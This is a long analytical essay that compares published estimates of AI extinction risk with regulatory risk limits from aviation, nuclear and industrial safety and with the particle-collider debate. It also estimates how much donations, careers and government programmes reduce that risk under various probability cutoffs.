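American nuclear safety goals compare a reactor's risks with those its neighbours already face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goals in 1986, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives their history. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for a person living within a mile. The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. The Commission thought neighbours would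 have no special reason to worry about additions that small. It also proposed that each reactor's chance of releasing a large amount of radioactive material should be below one in a million a year.

The superforecasters' figure is high by this standard too. HSE puts people's overall risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, so another 1 in 20,000 would raise it by 0.5%, five times the American ratio. The increase would be much larger relative to accidental deaths alone, which are a fraction of all deaths.

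The aviation limit is probably the best known of these numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the average probability of each such failure should be on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The aim is that it never happens during the working lives of all aircraft of that type. Spread over every hour until 2100, the superforecasters' chance of extinction is about six in a billion per hour, roughly six times the FAA's limit for each catastrophic failure in a single airliner.

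Besides using this number, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however improbable the failure, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. This is almost the reverse of probability discounting, because engineers must plan for events they think will not happen. The FAA began attaching probabilities to failures in 1982, as aircraft systems grew more complex, and intended them to supplement engineering judgement.

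### Where the AI estimates fall

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. This makes extinction estimates easy to place in HSE's bands. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the years, starting from the year the forecaster gave it.

| Estimate | Yearly average | HSE band for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts: extinction by 2100, 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
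| Tournament superforecasters: extinction by 2100, 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable |
| Sceptics in the 2023 debate: extinction or lasting collapse by 2100, 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable |
| Tournament superforecasters: extinction by 2030, 1 in a million | 1 in 8 million | Broadly acceptable |
| Thorstad: existential catastrophe by 2070, 1 in 5 million | 1 in 245 million | Broadly acceptable |

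The sceptics and Thorstad estimated the chance of events that some people might survive, so a person's risk of death would be somewhat lower than the table suggests. The same is true of the expert panel's 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which averages about 1 in 1,400 a year. If such a catastrophe killed only a tenth of people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 14,000 a year, just inside the tolerable band. The risk would be unacceptable if the catastrophe killed more than about a seventh of people on average.

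HSE also advises local authorities on whether to allow new housing near hazardous plants. It advises against most housing where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. The superforecasters' figure comes to 50 in a million, so HSE would advise against most new housing beside a chemical plant that posed that risk.

There is a duty to reduce risks in the tolerable band. For 8 billion people, a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year means an average of about 400,000 deaths a year. A precaution that cut the risk by 1% would prevent about 4,000 of them, a benefit worth about £4 billion a year at HSE's 2001 valuation. The rule would require the precaution even if it cost somewhat more than that.

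### Accidents that kill many people

The individual limits don't depend on how many people would die together. A 1 in 10,000 risk is the same for each person whether it threatens a village or a continent. Regulators assess societal risk separately, often with a graph called an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people. The curve for a chemical plant slopes downwards, because accidents that kill at least 100 people cannot be more frequent than accidents that kill at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and object to any plant whose curve goes above it.

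HSE fixes one point on such a line. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk to people living nearby, and ministers judged that risk just tolerable after some improvements.

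The simplest way to extend this to larger accidents is in proportion, so that twice as many deaths halves the permitted frequency. The number of deaths multiplied by the frequency then stays the same:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

The societal limit for an accident that kills 8 billion people is 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 800 billion a year. That is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit of 1 in 10,000. The two limits are equal for an accident that kills 100 people.

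The superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 is 40 million times this extended limit. Even Thorstad's estimate is more than 3,000 times the limit, if the event he had in mind would kill everyone. One of the few nonzero estimates below the limit is the tournament's lowest, 1 in 100 billion by 2100, which averages about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

Other starting points or weightings give stricter limits. In 1976 the committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety proposed a limit of one in a million a year for a reactor accident as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. If such a crash kills 100 people, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1 in 80 trillion a year. In 1980 the committee suggested weighting large accidents more heavily by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as much as about 4,000 separate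 deaths. With that weighting, HSE's starting point gives a limit of about 1 in 35 trillion a year.

### How far can these rules stretch?

HSE's criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the toll by 160 million. In a separate document on nuclear power, HSE says that the same limits need not apply to every industry, because some industries' hazards are arguably easier to accept than others. There is no official basis for treating 1 in 800 billion as the extinction risk that British regulators would tolerate.

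The criterion also covers one site at a time, while the forecasts cover every AI system in the world. But even if a million separate AI projects shared the superforecasters' risk equally, each would pose a risk of 1 in 20 billion a year, which is 40 times the extended limit.

A more serious difference is that engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will fail partly from records of past accidents and faulty equipment, while AI forecasters have no such records. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a powerful new technology has less than a 1 in 800 billion chance a year of causing extinction, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far greater than that. In practice the limit would ban anything that could conceivably end humanity, whether or not it was really dangerous.

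However, an AI developer could not avoid HSE's unacceptable band by pointing out that nobody can measure the risk. Where the data are too thin to estimate a risk, HSE works from credible scenarios of what could go wrong, and it becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

Developers could more plausibly appeal to the benefits. Suppose that AI cut the yearly risk of death by one hundredth, from 1 in 100 to 0.99 in 100. Each person's risk would fall by 1 in 10,000 a year, twice what the superforecasters' extinction risk adds. Someone who cared only about the chance of dying this year might accept that exchange, but someone who also cared about future generations might not, because delaying medical progress by ten years would mean many more deaths but, unlike extinction, would leave people alive to benefit from it.

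HSE allows this kind of trade in the tolerable band and normally forbids it above it. It also objects to relying on costs and benefits alone, because it says society regards some risks as unacceptable when "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this rules out a probability cutoff for the worst outcomes, although HSE does not say which outcomes it means.

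### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have already had to decide how much risk of global catastrophe an experiment may carry. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of an unusual form of matter that would absorb ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. The laboratory asked a panel of physicists to investigate, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also studied the scenario. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the Brookhaven panel concluded that theory "firmly excluded" the disaster and that the empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

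The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those in the collider. It would not have survived if such collisions often made killer strangelets. This empirical evidence sets an upper bound on the danger, but the bound depends on assumptions about how strangelets form and move. For ten years of running the collider, the Brookhaven panel's revised bounds ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000. The CERN group based its bound on how often stars explode, and its main figure was 1 in 50 million.

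Both groups at first presented bounds like these as reassuring on their own. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied them by the 6 billion people then alive. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 deaths on average, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same average toll is at least as bad for a risk-averse society. The leader of the CERN group called it absurd to multiply the bound by the world's population.

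The CERN group had also said that its bound made running the collider safe for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each. If every run had a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster, the most the bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The Brookhaven panel's first version said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the panel removed such remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

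Kent based an acceptable level on British policy for radioactive waste, under which operators should keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year. The accidents it covers would typically kill about five people. Scaled by the number of deaths, this means the risk of killing everyone should be well below 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. That is roughly a thousand times stricter than the extension of HSE's rule, mainly because Kent started from the level at which operators may stop reducing a risk, while HSE's 1 in 5,000 is the highest risk it will tolerate. Counting future generations as well, Kent suggested a level of 10⁻²² a year.

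Kent considered several objections to these limits. One was that they leave out the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. He partly agreed, but replied that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible. Another was that standards this strict would stop all progress. Kent thought it was too early to conclude this, since more research before the collider started could have lowered the bounds considerably.

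Some people involved in the collider decisions discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one. He compared this reasoning to that of an industry that killed 10,000 people a year and defended itself by saying they would all have died eventually. The superforecasters' estimate for AI exceeds even this limit, by a factor of about 50,000.

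An earlier, looser limit concerned the first atomic bomb test. Physicists at Los Alamos had considered beforehand whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later reportedly said that he would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind this number, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept that risk to build the bomb in wartime. The superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a thousand times as high as his limit.

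The comparison with colliders is worse for AI because the collider figures were upper bounds, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is their estimate of the risk itself. Kent agreed that the true collider risk was zero if current theory is right. AI also has no equivalent of the Moon, since no natural process has already repeated the experiment billions of times. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wrote that scientists routinely drop a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the question is whether the world will end.

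Kent mainly recommended that governments agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment help judge whether it stays within that level.

### Limits for AI

AI rules follow only part of this advice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, tells developers how to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter. Under Commitment 4, developers who sign the code promise to specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model.

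The developers choose the level themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, before they assess the model. This prevents a company from relaxing its standard when it wants to release a product, but the standard may have been lax from the start. Under the code, developers are also asked to include a safety margin to cover mistakes in testing, people getting around safeguards, and later improvements in a model's abilities.

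A developer can follow the code without stating a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as ranges of probability and damage. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where the FAA, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

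Most developers set limits on what a model can do instead of on how likely it is to cause harm. A typical threshold is the ability to enable someone without expertise to make and use a biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the company promises stronger safeguards or holds back the release. Testers can measure abilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of an attack. But the same ability could carry a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, depending on who has access to the model and how well the safeguards work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help a model gives to a weapon-maker, are too vague to enforce consistently.

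*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' safety policies partly on whether the companies state how much risk they will tolerate. It gives one company 8% on this point because the company's policy only implies a tolerance, through thresholds for dangerous abilities. It recommends that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability together with a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

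Some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then climb without anyone exceeding a limit. If each release is allowed to be a tenth more dangerous than the one before, the 25th will be more than ten times as dangerous as the starting point. HSE's limits avoid this problem because they stay the same regardless of what neighbouring plants do.

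Some researchers want to bring AI closer to older industries by having developers produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that the probability of a catastrophe during a model's period of use is below an agreed threshold. Others have begun to build the risk models that such an argument would need. They break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each, and one group has done this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues say that loss of control over AI is harder to quantify because there is no relevant historical data. A threshold for that risk would have to rest on the same kind of judgement as the forecasts.

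Regulators could borrow the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures without agreeing on any probability. A developer would have to show that the failure of any one safeguard, however reliable it seemed, could not lead to catastrophe. The FAA counts several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. This would be hard to show for AI, because two safeguards that rely on similar models might miss the same danger.

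## How much can one donation, career or programme reduce the risk?

Even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 20, one person's chance of preventing it is far smaller. Leaving asteroids aside, published figures imply that a $10,000 donation reduces the probability of catastrophe by between 1 in 5 quadrillion and 1 in 100 million. For one person's research over several years, the range is 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. For a government programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars, the reduction is about 1 in 1,000 or more.

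Nobody has measured how much one donation, career or programme reduces the risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate such effects, lists randomized trials as impossible and direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible only "with effort". Most of the figures below come from multiplying a guess about the risk by a guess about how much of it money or work would remove.

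### From $1 billion to $10,000

The simplest calculation starts from two deliberately cautious assumptions in Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*:

1. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next 100 years is at least 0.1%. This is a fiftieth of the 5% that AI researchers gave as their median answer in an early survey.
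2. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove at least 1% of that risk.

Together they give a reduction of 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for $1 billion. Kosonen divides this by 100,000 to get the effect of a $10,000 donation, which is 1 in 10 billion. This is the absolute reduction, the amount by which the probability falls, and is the figure to compare with a cutoff. The relative reduction, the share of the risk that the donation removes, is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times larger.

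Kosonen makes the same calculation for pandemics and asteroids.

| | AI | Pandemics | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 15 billion |
| Spending considered | $1 billion | $250 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Share of the risk it removes | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction for $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

The pandemic risk is an average of two low estimates, and published figures range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Using the highest would make the donation's estimated effect about 440 times as large. The asteroid risk is small because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids more than 10 km across. The chance that an undiscovered one hits the Earth this century is about 1 in 150 million, and Kosonen assumes that 1 in 100 such collisions would cause extinction.

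A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving all 8 billion people alive can still matter to someone who maximizes expected value, because it saves 0.8 of a life on average, before counting future generations. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves 2.5 lives.

### What it costs to reach each cutoff

If the effect is proportional to the money, each dollar spent on AI safety reduces the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁴. Dividing a cutoff by this number gives the spending needed to reach that cutoff. The last column repeats the calculation for a 10% risk, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century.

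| Cutoff | Spending needed if the risk is 0.1% | Spending needed if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Monton's, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents | A twentieth of a cent |
| Tarsney's, 1 in 1 billion | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Lewis's, 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Condorcet's, 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | $6.9 million |
| Daniel Bernoulli's, 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Buffon's, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
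| Buffon's for money, 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If the risk is 10%, a $10,000 donation reduces the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million. If the risk is 0.38%, the tournament superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100, the reduction is about 1 in 2.6 billion. The reduction is above Monton's cutoff in every case, but above Tarsney's only if the risk is at least 1%.

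The last column assumes that $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk when the risk is a hundred times higher, which may be too optimistic. One reason to think the risk is 10% is that advanced AI may be very hard to control, and if it is, the same research would probably remove a smaller share of the risk. If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of a 10% risk, every sum in that column would be ten times larger.

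The size of the risk also limits how much any action can reduce it. If the risk is 0.1%, an action would have to eliminate it completely to reach Buffon's cutoff for money, and no action could reach d'Alembert's cutoff of 1 in 128.

### Why the effect may not be proportional to the money

These calculations assume that the ten-billionth dollar is as useful as the first, but the search for asteroids suggests that later dollars can be far less useful. According to figures Kosonen cites, each $100 that NASA spent on its Spaceguard Survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion, which is also Monton's cutoff. Further searching would reduce the risk by less than a 1,600th as much per dollar, because the survey and its successors have already found most of the asteroids they were looking for.

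AI safety may follow the same pattern. If people fund the best projects first, the first dollars achieve more than the average over $1 billion, and the last dollars achieve less. This matters little if returns fall slowly. Suppose each $1 billion removes 1% of whatever risk remains. Lowering a 0.1% risk by Buffon's 1 in 10,000 then takes about $10.5 billion, instead of the $10 billion it would take if returns stayed constant. But returns could fall much faster, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure dates from 2021, when funders had spent less on the problem.

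A different difficulty with small sums is that five cents pays for only a few seconds of a researcher's time, and it is hard to believe that those seconds do anything. The usual answer is that a small donation has a small chance of a large effect. Suppose a laboratory hires another researcher each time it raises $200,000. A $10,000 donation has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering a hire, and if it does, it brings about everything the new researcher achieves. On average, this equals the proportional figure of a twentieth of the researcher's work, provided that the donor has no idea how close the laboratory is to its next hire. If the laboratory already has more money than it can use, or a foundation will make up any shortfall, the donation may add nothing to its research.

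### A deliberately pessimistic figure

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney estimates how much $1 million could raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. His number is much lower, and he derives it without estimating the risk from any particular danger.

1. If everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could surely raise that probability by at least one percentage point.
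2. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that time.
3. A budget of $1 million hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total.
4. If every hour counts equally, the $1 million raises the probability of survival by two trillionths of 1%, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

On this estimate, a $10,000 donation reduces the risk by 1 in 5 quadrillion, which is less than half of Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion. A donor would need to give $25,000 to reach Monton's cutoff, $50 billion to reach a cutoff of one in a billion, and $50 trillion to reach one in a million.

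Tarsney calls the result almost certainly far too pessimistic, and chose it so that the case for working on the far future would be as hard to make as possible. Humanity has spent very little of its effort on survival so far, so the next hour of work should achieve more than the average hour would if humanity committed itself totally to survival for a thousand years. Work done now can also prevent disasters in every later century, whereas work done 500 years from now cannot prevent any that happen before then. He says raising the figure by several orders of magnitude would be justifiable.

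Per dollar, Greaves and MacAskill's figure is 500,000 times Tarsney's. Tarsney also calculates that $1 million spent on countering engineered or accidentally released diseases might reduce the risk by between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The top of this range is 12,500 times the bottom, entirely because estimates of the danger differ by that much. Even the bottom is three times his figure above.

### Government programmes

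In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction.

Shulman and Thornley defend the lower figure with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds, each consistent with what people know about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in the next decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they do not derive the figure from the effects of the separate measures.

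Shulman and Thornley's breakdown of costs and risks gives some reason to doubt the higher figure of 0.5 percentage points. Starting from Ord's estimates, they put the total risk at about 1.85% for the decade, so a cut that large would remove more than a quarter of it. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs they itemize goes on pandemics. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 3% per century, or about 0.3% per decade, so even eliminating that risk would leave at least 0.2 points to come from the $10 billion for AI and the $10 billion for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley can reply that 3% is too low for their purposes, because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

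If its effect is spread evenly over its budget, the programme reduces the probability of catastrophe by between 1 in 40 billion and 1 in 8 billion for each $10,000 spent. That is close to Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 10 billion, although most of the money would go to dangers other than AI. At their rate, the $10 billion for AI would by itself reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's cutoff.

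The economist Charles Jones allows for diminishing returns explicitly. In the baseline case of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the risk of extinction from AI is 1% over about a decade, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income removes half of this removable part, spending a second year's removes half of what is left, and so on. If y is the number of years' income spent, then:

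remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ʸ

Spending one year's national income, about $28 trillion for the United States, therefore reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400, and spending a second year's income reduces it by half as much. Jones's preferred policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

On this formula, the first $1 billion would reduce the risk by about 1 in 8 million, and the first $10,000 by about 1 in 800 billion. That is an eightieth of Greaves and MacAskill's figure, even though Jones assumes ten times as much risk. But Jones chose round numbers and varied them widely to see how the best policy depends on them. In a third of the simulations, mostly those with a low risk or ineffective spending, the best policy was to spend nothing. The model is better evidence about whether very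 large budgets could be worthwhile than about how much the first dollars would reduce the risk.

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) gives an older and rougher estimate, which covers human extinction from any cause. It puts the cost of reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01% at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. Counting one year's spending, each $10,000 would reduce the probability by between 1 in 3.5 trillion and 1 in 1.1 billion. This range includes all the figures for AI except Tarsney's and those that assume a 10% risk.

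### Careers

Estimates for individual researchers usually start with the whole field and divide by the number of people in it. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* does this twice:

- **Low case.** The field has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, and 10,000 researchers share the credit for 20 years' work. Each reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million.
- **Middle case.** The field has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, and 2,500 researchers share the credit for five years' work. Each reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000.

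These are absolute reductions only if the 1% and 5% are percentage points. The post describes them as decreases in the final risk, but multiplies them by all the years of life at stake, as if extinction were otherwise certain. If the 5% is a share of a 10% risk, the middle figure falls to one in a million.

Dividing the total chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers also overestimates what one more researcher would add. In a comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a reader points out that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would, so later researchers add less than earlier ones.

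A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to allow for this in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, which comes with a calculator for testing different assumptions. The default calculation has four main steps:

1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
2. Each doubling of the total research ever done on AI safety removes 5% of the risk.
3. A new graduate works for 3.6 years before the arrival of human-level AI ends the career. Because junior researchers produce less, this counts as 1.7 years of average work, out of a total of about 15,000.
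4. If the graduate had not taken the job, someone else would have done most of the same work, so only 30% of the effect counts.

Multiplying these gives a reduction of about 1 in 54 million. The student found no measurements to support the 5% or the 30%, and describes the 30% as a judgement call.

The first number, 0.75%, was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. With that figure, the same career reduces the risk by about 1 in 1.6 million. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

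Estimates for careers and for donations are hard to reconcile. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as Tarsney assumes, five years of work costs $500,000. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, that sum reduces the risk by 1 in 200 million, while the middle case above gives a reduction of 1 in 100,000, 2,000 times as much. Researchers may be worth more than their salaries, but a gap this large mainly reflects different guesses about the danger and about how much research can do.

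### Work that makes things worse

All these calculations assume that the effort helps. One reader of the student's post argues that much past safety research did harm, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another thinks it is hard for such work to have no effect, since even useless research takes attention away from something better.

A third reader gives the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model for a small project on AI misalignment. Under these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference, and any difference it does make has a 70% chance of being good. It therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the harm would be as large as the help, the risk of harm cancels about 43% of the expected benefit.

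Greaves and MacAskill's "at least 1%" is a cautious estimate of how much $1 billion would help, but someone who thinks safety spending is as likely to speed up dangerous systems as to restrain them should put its expected effect at zero. This weakens the claim that the conservative figures are lower bounds.

### Suppositions and prices

Some of the smallest numbers in this debate are hypothetical rather than estimates of what a real project would achieve. In 2013, Nick Bostrom considered reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, to show that even so small a reduction would be worth more than saving a billion lives if the future could contain enough people. On Tarsney's pessimistic figure, a reduction of that size would cost 50 cents.

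Greaves and MacAskill similarly suppose a reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, and calculate that it would be worth a million lives if 10¹⁴ people are still to come. By their estimate of how much AI safety spending reduces risk, a reduction of that size would cost $1 million.

The amount a funder would pay to reduce risk can also be mistaken for an estimate of what the reduction would cost. A contributor to *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) was comfortable paying about $100 million for a project that reliably reduced existential risk by 0.01%, and leaned against paying $1 billion. This reflects how much the contributor valued the reduction, and does not establish that any project could achieve it for that amount. On Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures, the same reduction would cost $10 billion.

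### Comparison with the cutoffs

The table lists the estimates from smallest to largest. They are relevant only if a cutoff applies to one's own chance of preventing the catastrophe rather than the probability that it happens.

| Effort | Event | Reduction in probability | Position among the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for asteroid detection (Kosonen) | Extinction | 1 in 33,000 trillion | Below Monton's |
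| $10,000 at Tarsney's pessimistic rate | End of humanity within 1,000 years | 1 in 5,000 trillion | Below Monton's |
| $10,000 against pandemics (Kosonen) | Extinction | 1 in 50 trillion | Between Monton's and Tarsney's |
| $10,000 in Jones's baseline case | Extinction from AI | 1 in 800 billion | Between Monton's and Tarsney's |
| $10,000 for AI safety, risk of 0.1% | AI catastrophe as bad as extinction | 1 in 10 billion | Between Monton's and Tarsney's |
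| $10,000 for AI safety, risk of 10% | AI catastrophe as bad as extinction | 1 in 100 million | Between Tarsney's and Lewis's |
| 20 years of research, low case | Extinction from AI | 1 in 100 million | Between Tarsney's and Lewis's |
| 3.6 years of research, student's calculator | AI catastrophe | 1 in 54 million | Between Tarsney's and Lewis's |
| Five years of research, middle case | Extinction from AI | 1 in 100,000 | Equal to Daniel Bernoulli's |
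| $1 billion for AI safety, risk of 0.1% | AI catastrophe as bad as extinction | 1 in 100,000 | Equal to Daniel Bernoulli's |
| $400 billion programme (Shulman and Thornley) | Death of at least 5 billion people | At least 1 in 1,000 | At or above Buffon's for money |
| One year of US national income (Jones) | Extinction from AI | 1 in 400 | Above Buffon's for money |

Monton's cutoff excludes almost nothing that a donor to AI safety might do. Under Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, only governments and the very largest funders can reduce the risk enough to count, and even they would need to spend billions if the risk is 0.1%. The size of the risk matters most to an ordinary donor under Tarsney's cutoff of one in a billion, because a $10,000 gift reduces the risk by less than that if the risk is 0.1% and by more if it is 10%. Unless people may add their contributions together before applying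 the cutoff, no $10,000 donation in the table counts at one in a million, and a researcher's career counts only on the most optimistic of the three estimates.

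## Should the cutoff apply to the catastrophe or to the chance of preventing it?

By cautious estimates, the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 100 years is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a $10,000 donation prevents one is about 1 in 10 billion. If the cutoff falls between those probabilities, whether the donation counts depends on the reading. On the outcome-based reading, the catastrophe is likely enough to count, so the small reduction in its probability counts too. On the difference-making reading, the chance of preventing it is small enough to ignore, so the donation is worthless as protection against AI. The general cutoffs of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli, Condorcet and Tarsney all fall between the two probabilities, as does Lewis's cutoff of one in a million. Monton's cutoff is so low that the donation counts on either reading.

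### One donation, two verdicts

Kosonen imagines a donor, Shivani, and divides the ways the world might be into three states.

| State | Probability | If Shivani gives $10,000 | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe whatever she does | About 0.001 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Her donation decides | 10⁻¹⁰ | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| No catastrophe whatever she does | About 0.999 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

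Suppose her cutoff is one in a million. Under naive discounting, she compares the cutoff with the probability of each outcome. A catastrophe has a probability of about 0.001 whether or not she gives, so she doesn't ignore it, and she counts the full 10⁻¹⁰ reduction in its probability. Tail discounting gives the same result.

Under state discounting, Shivani compares the cutoff with the probability of each state, so she strikes out the middle row. In the two remaining rows, giving and doing nothing lead to the same outcome, so she has no reason to give. Malaria nets save about two lives in every state, so she should buy nets. Raising the stakes would not change this, because the only row in which her donation matters is gone. A higher risk of catastrophe would not change it either, unless it also raised her own chance of preventing one. Even if the first row had a probability of one half,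 the probability of the middle row could still be 10⁻¹⁰.

The outcome-based reading does not by itself show that AI safety is the better choice. At Kosonen's unrounded figure of 2.5 lives saved for $10,000 of nets, a 1 in 10 billion reduction in risk does more good only if a catastrophe would kill or prevent the births of more than 25 billion people, which means counting people not yet born. Tail discounting also excludes the best possible futures if they are improbable enough, such as those in which humanity settles other planets. Kosonen argues that the remaining futures still contain enough people. With 11 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, humanity would need to last only about 265 more years on average. An estimate based on natural dangers alone gives at least 87,000 years, or 12 trillion lives, in which case the donation to AI safety would save 1,200 lives on average.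 That estimate leaves out the man-made dangers that Shivani is worried about, but a small fraction of those 12 trillion lives would be enough for AI safety to do more good than nets.

### Why tail discounting keeps extinction in view

The two outcome-based methods give different results for very improbable catastrophes. The chance that an asteroid causes human extinction in the next 100 years is about 1 in 15 billion. If Shivani treats this as a separate outcome and has a cutoff of 1 in a billion, she ignores it under naive discounting.

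Tail discounting probably does not ignore extinction, because it removes only the very worst and very best outcomes, and extinction is probably neither. Kosonen points out that some futures could be worse than extinction, for instance if the suffering of people and animals outweighed everything good in their lives. Others would be better. If the worse futures and the better futures each have a total probability above the cutoff, extinction stays in the calculation, however improbable it is. Suppose worse futures have a probability of 1%, extinction has a probability of one in 15 billion, and better futures make up the rest. At a cutoff of one in a billion, tail discounting removes only the worst billionth and the best billionth of the probability, so extinction still counts.

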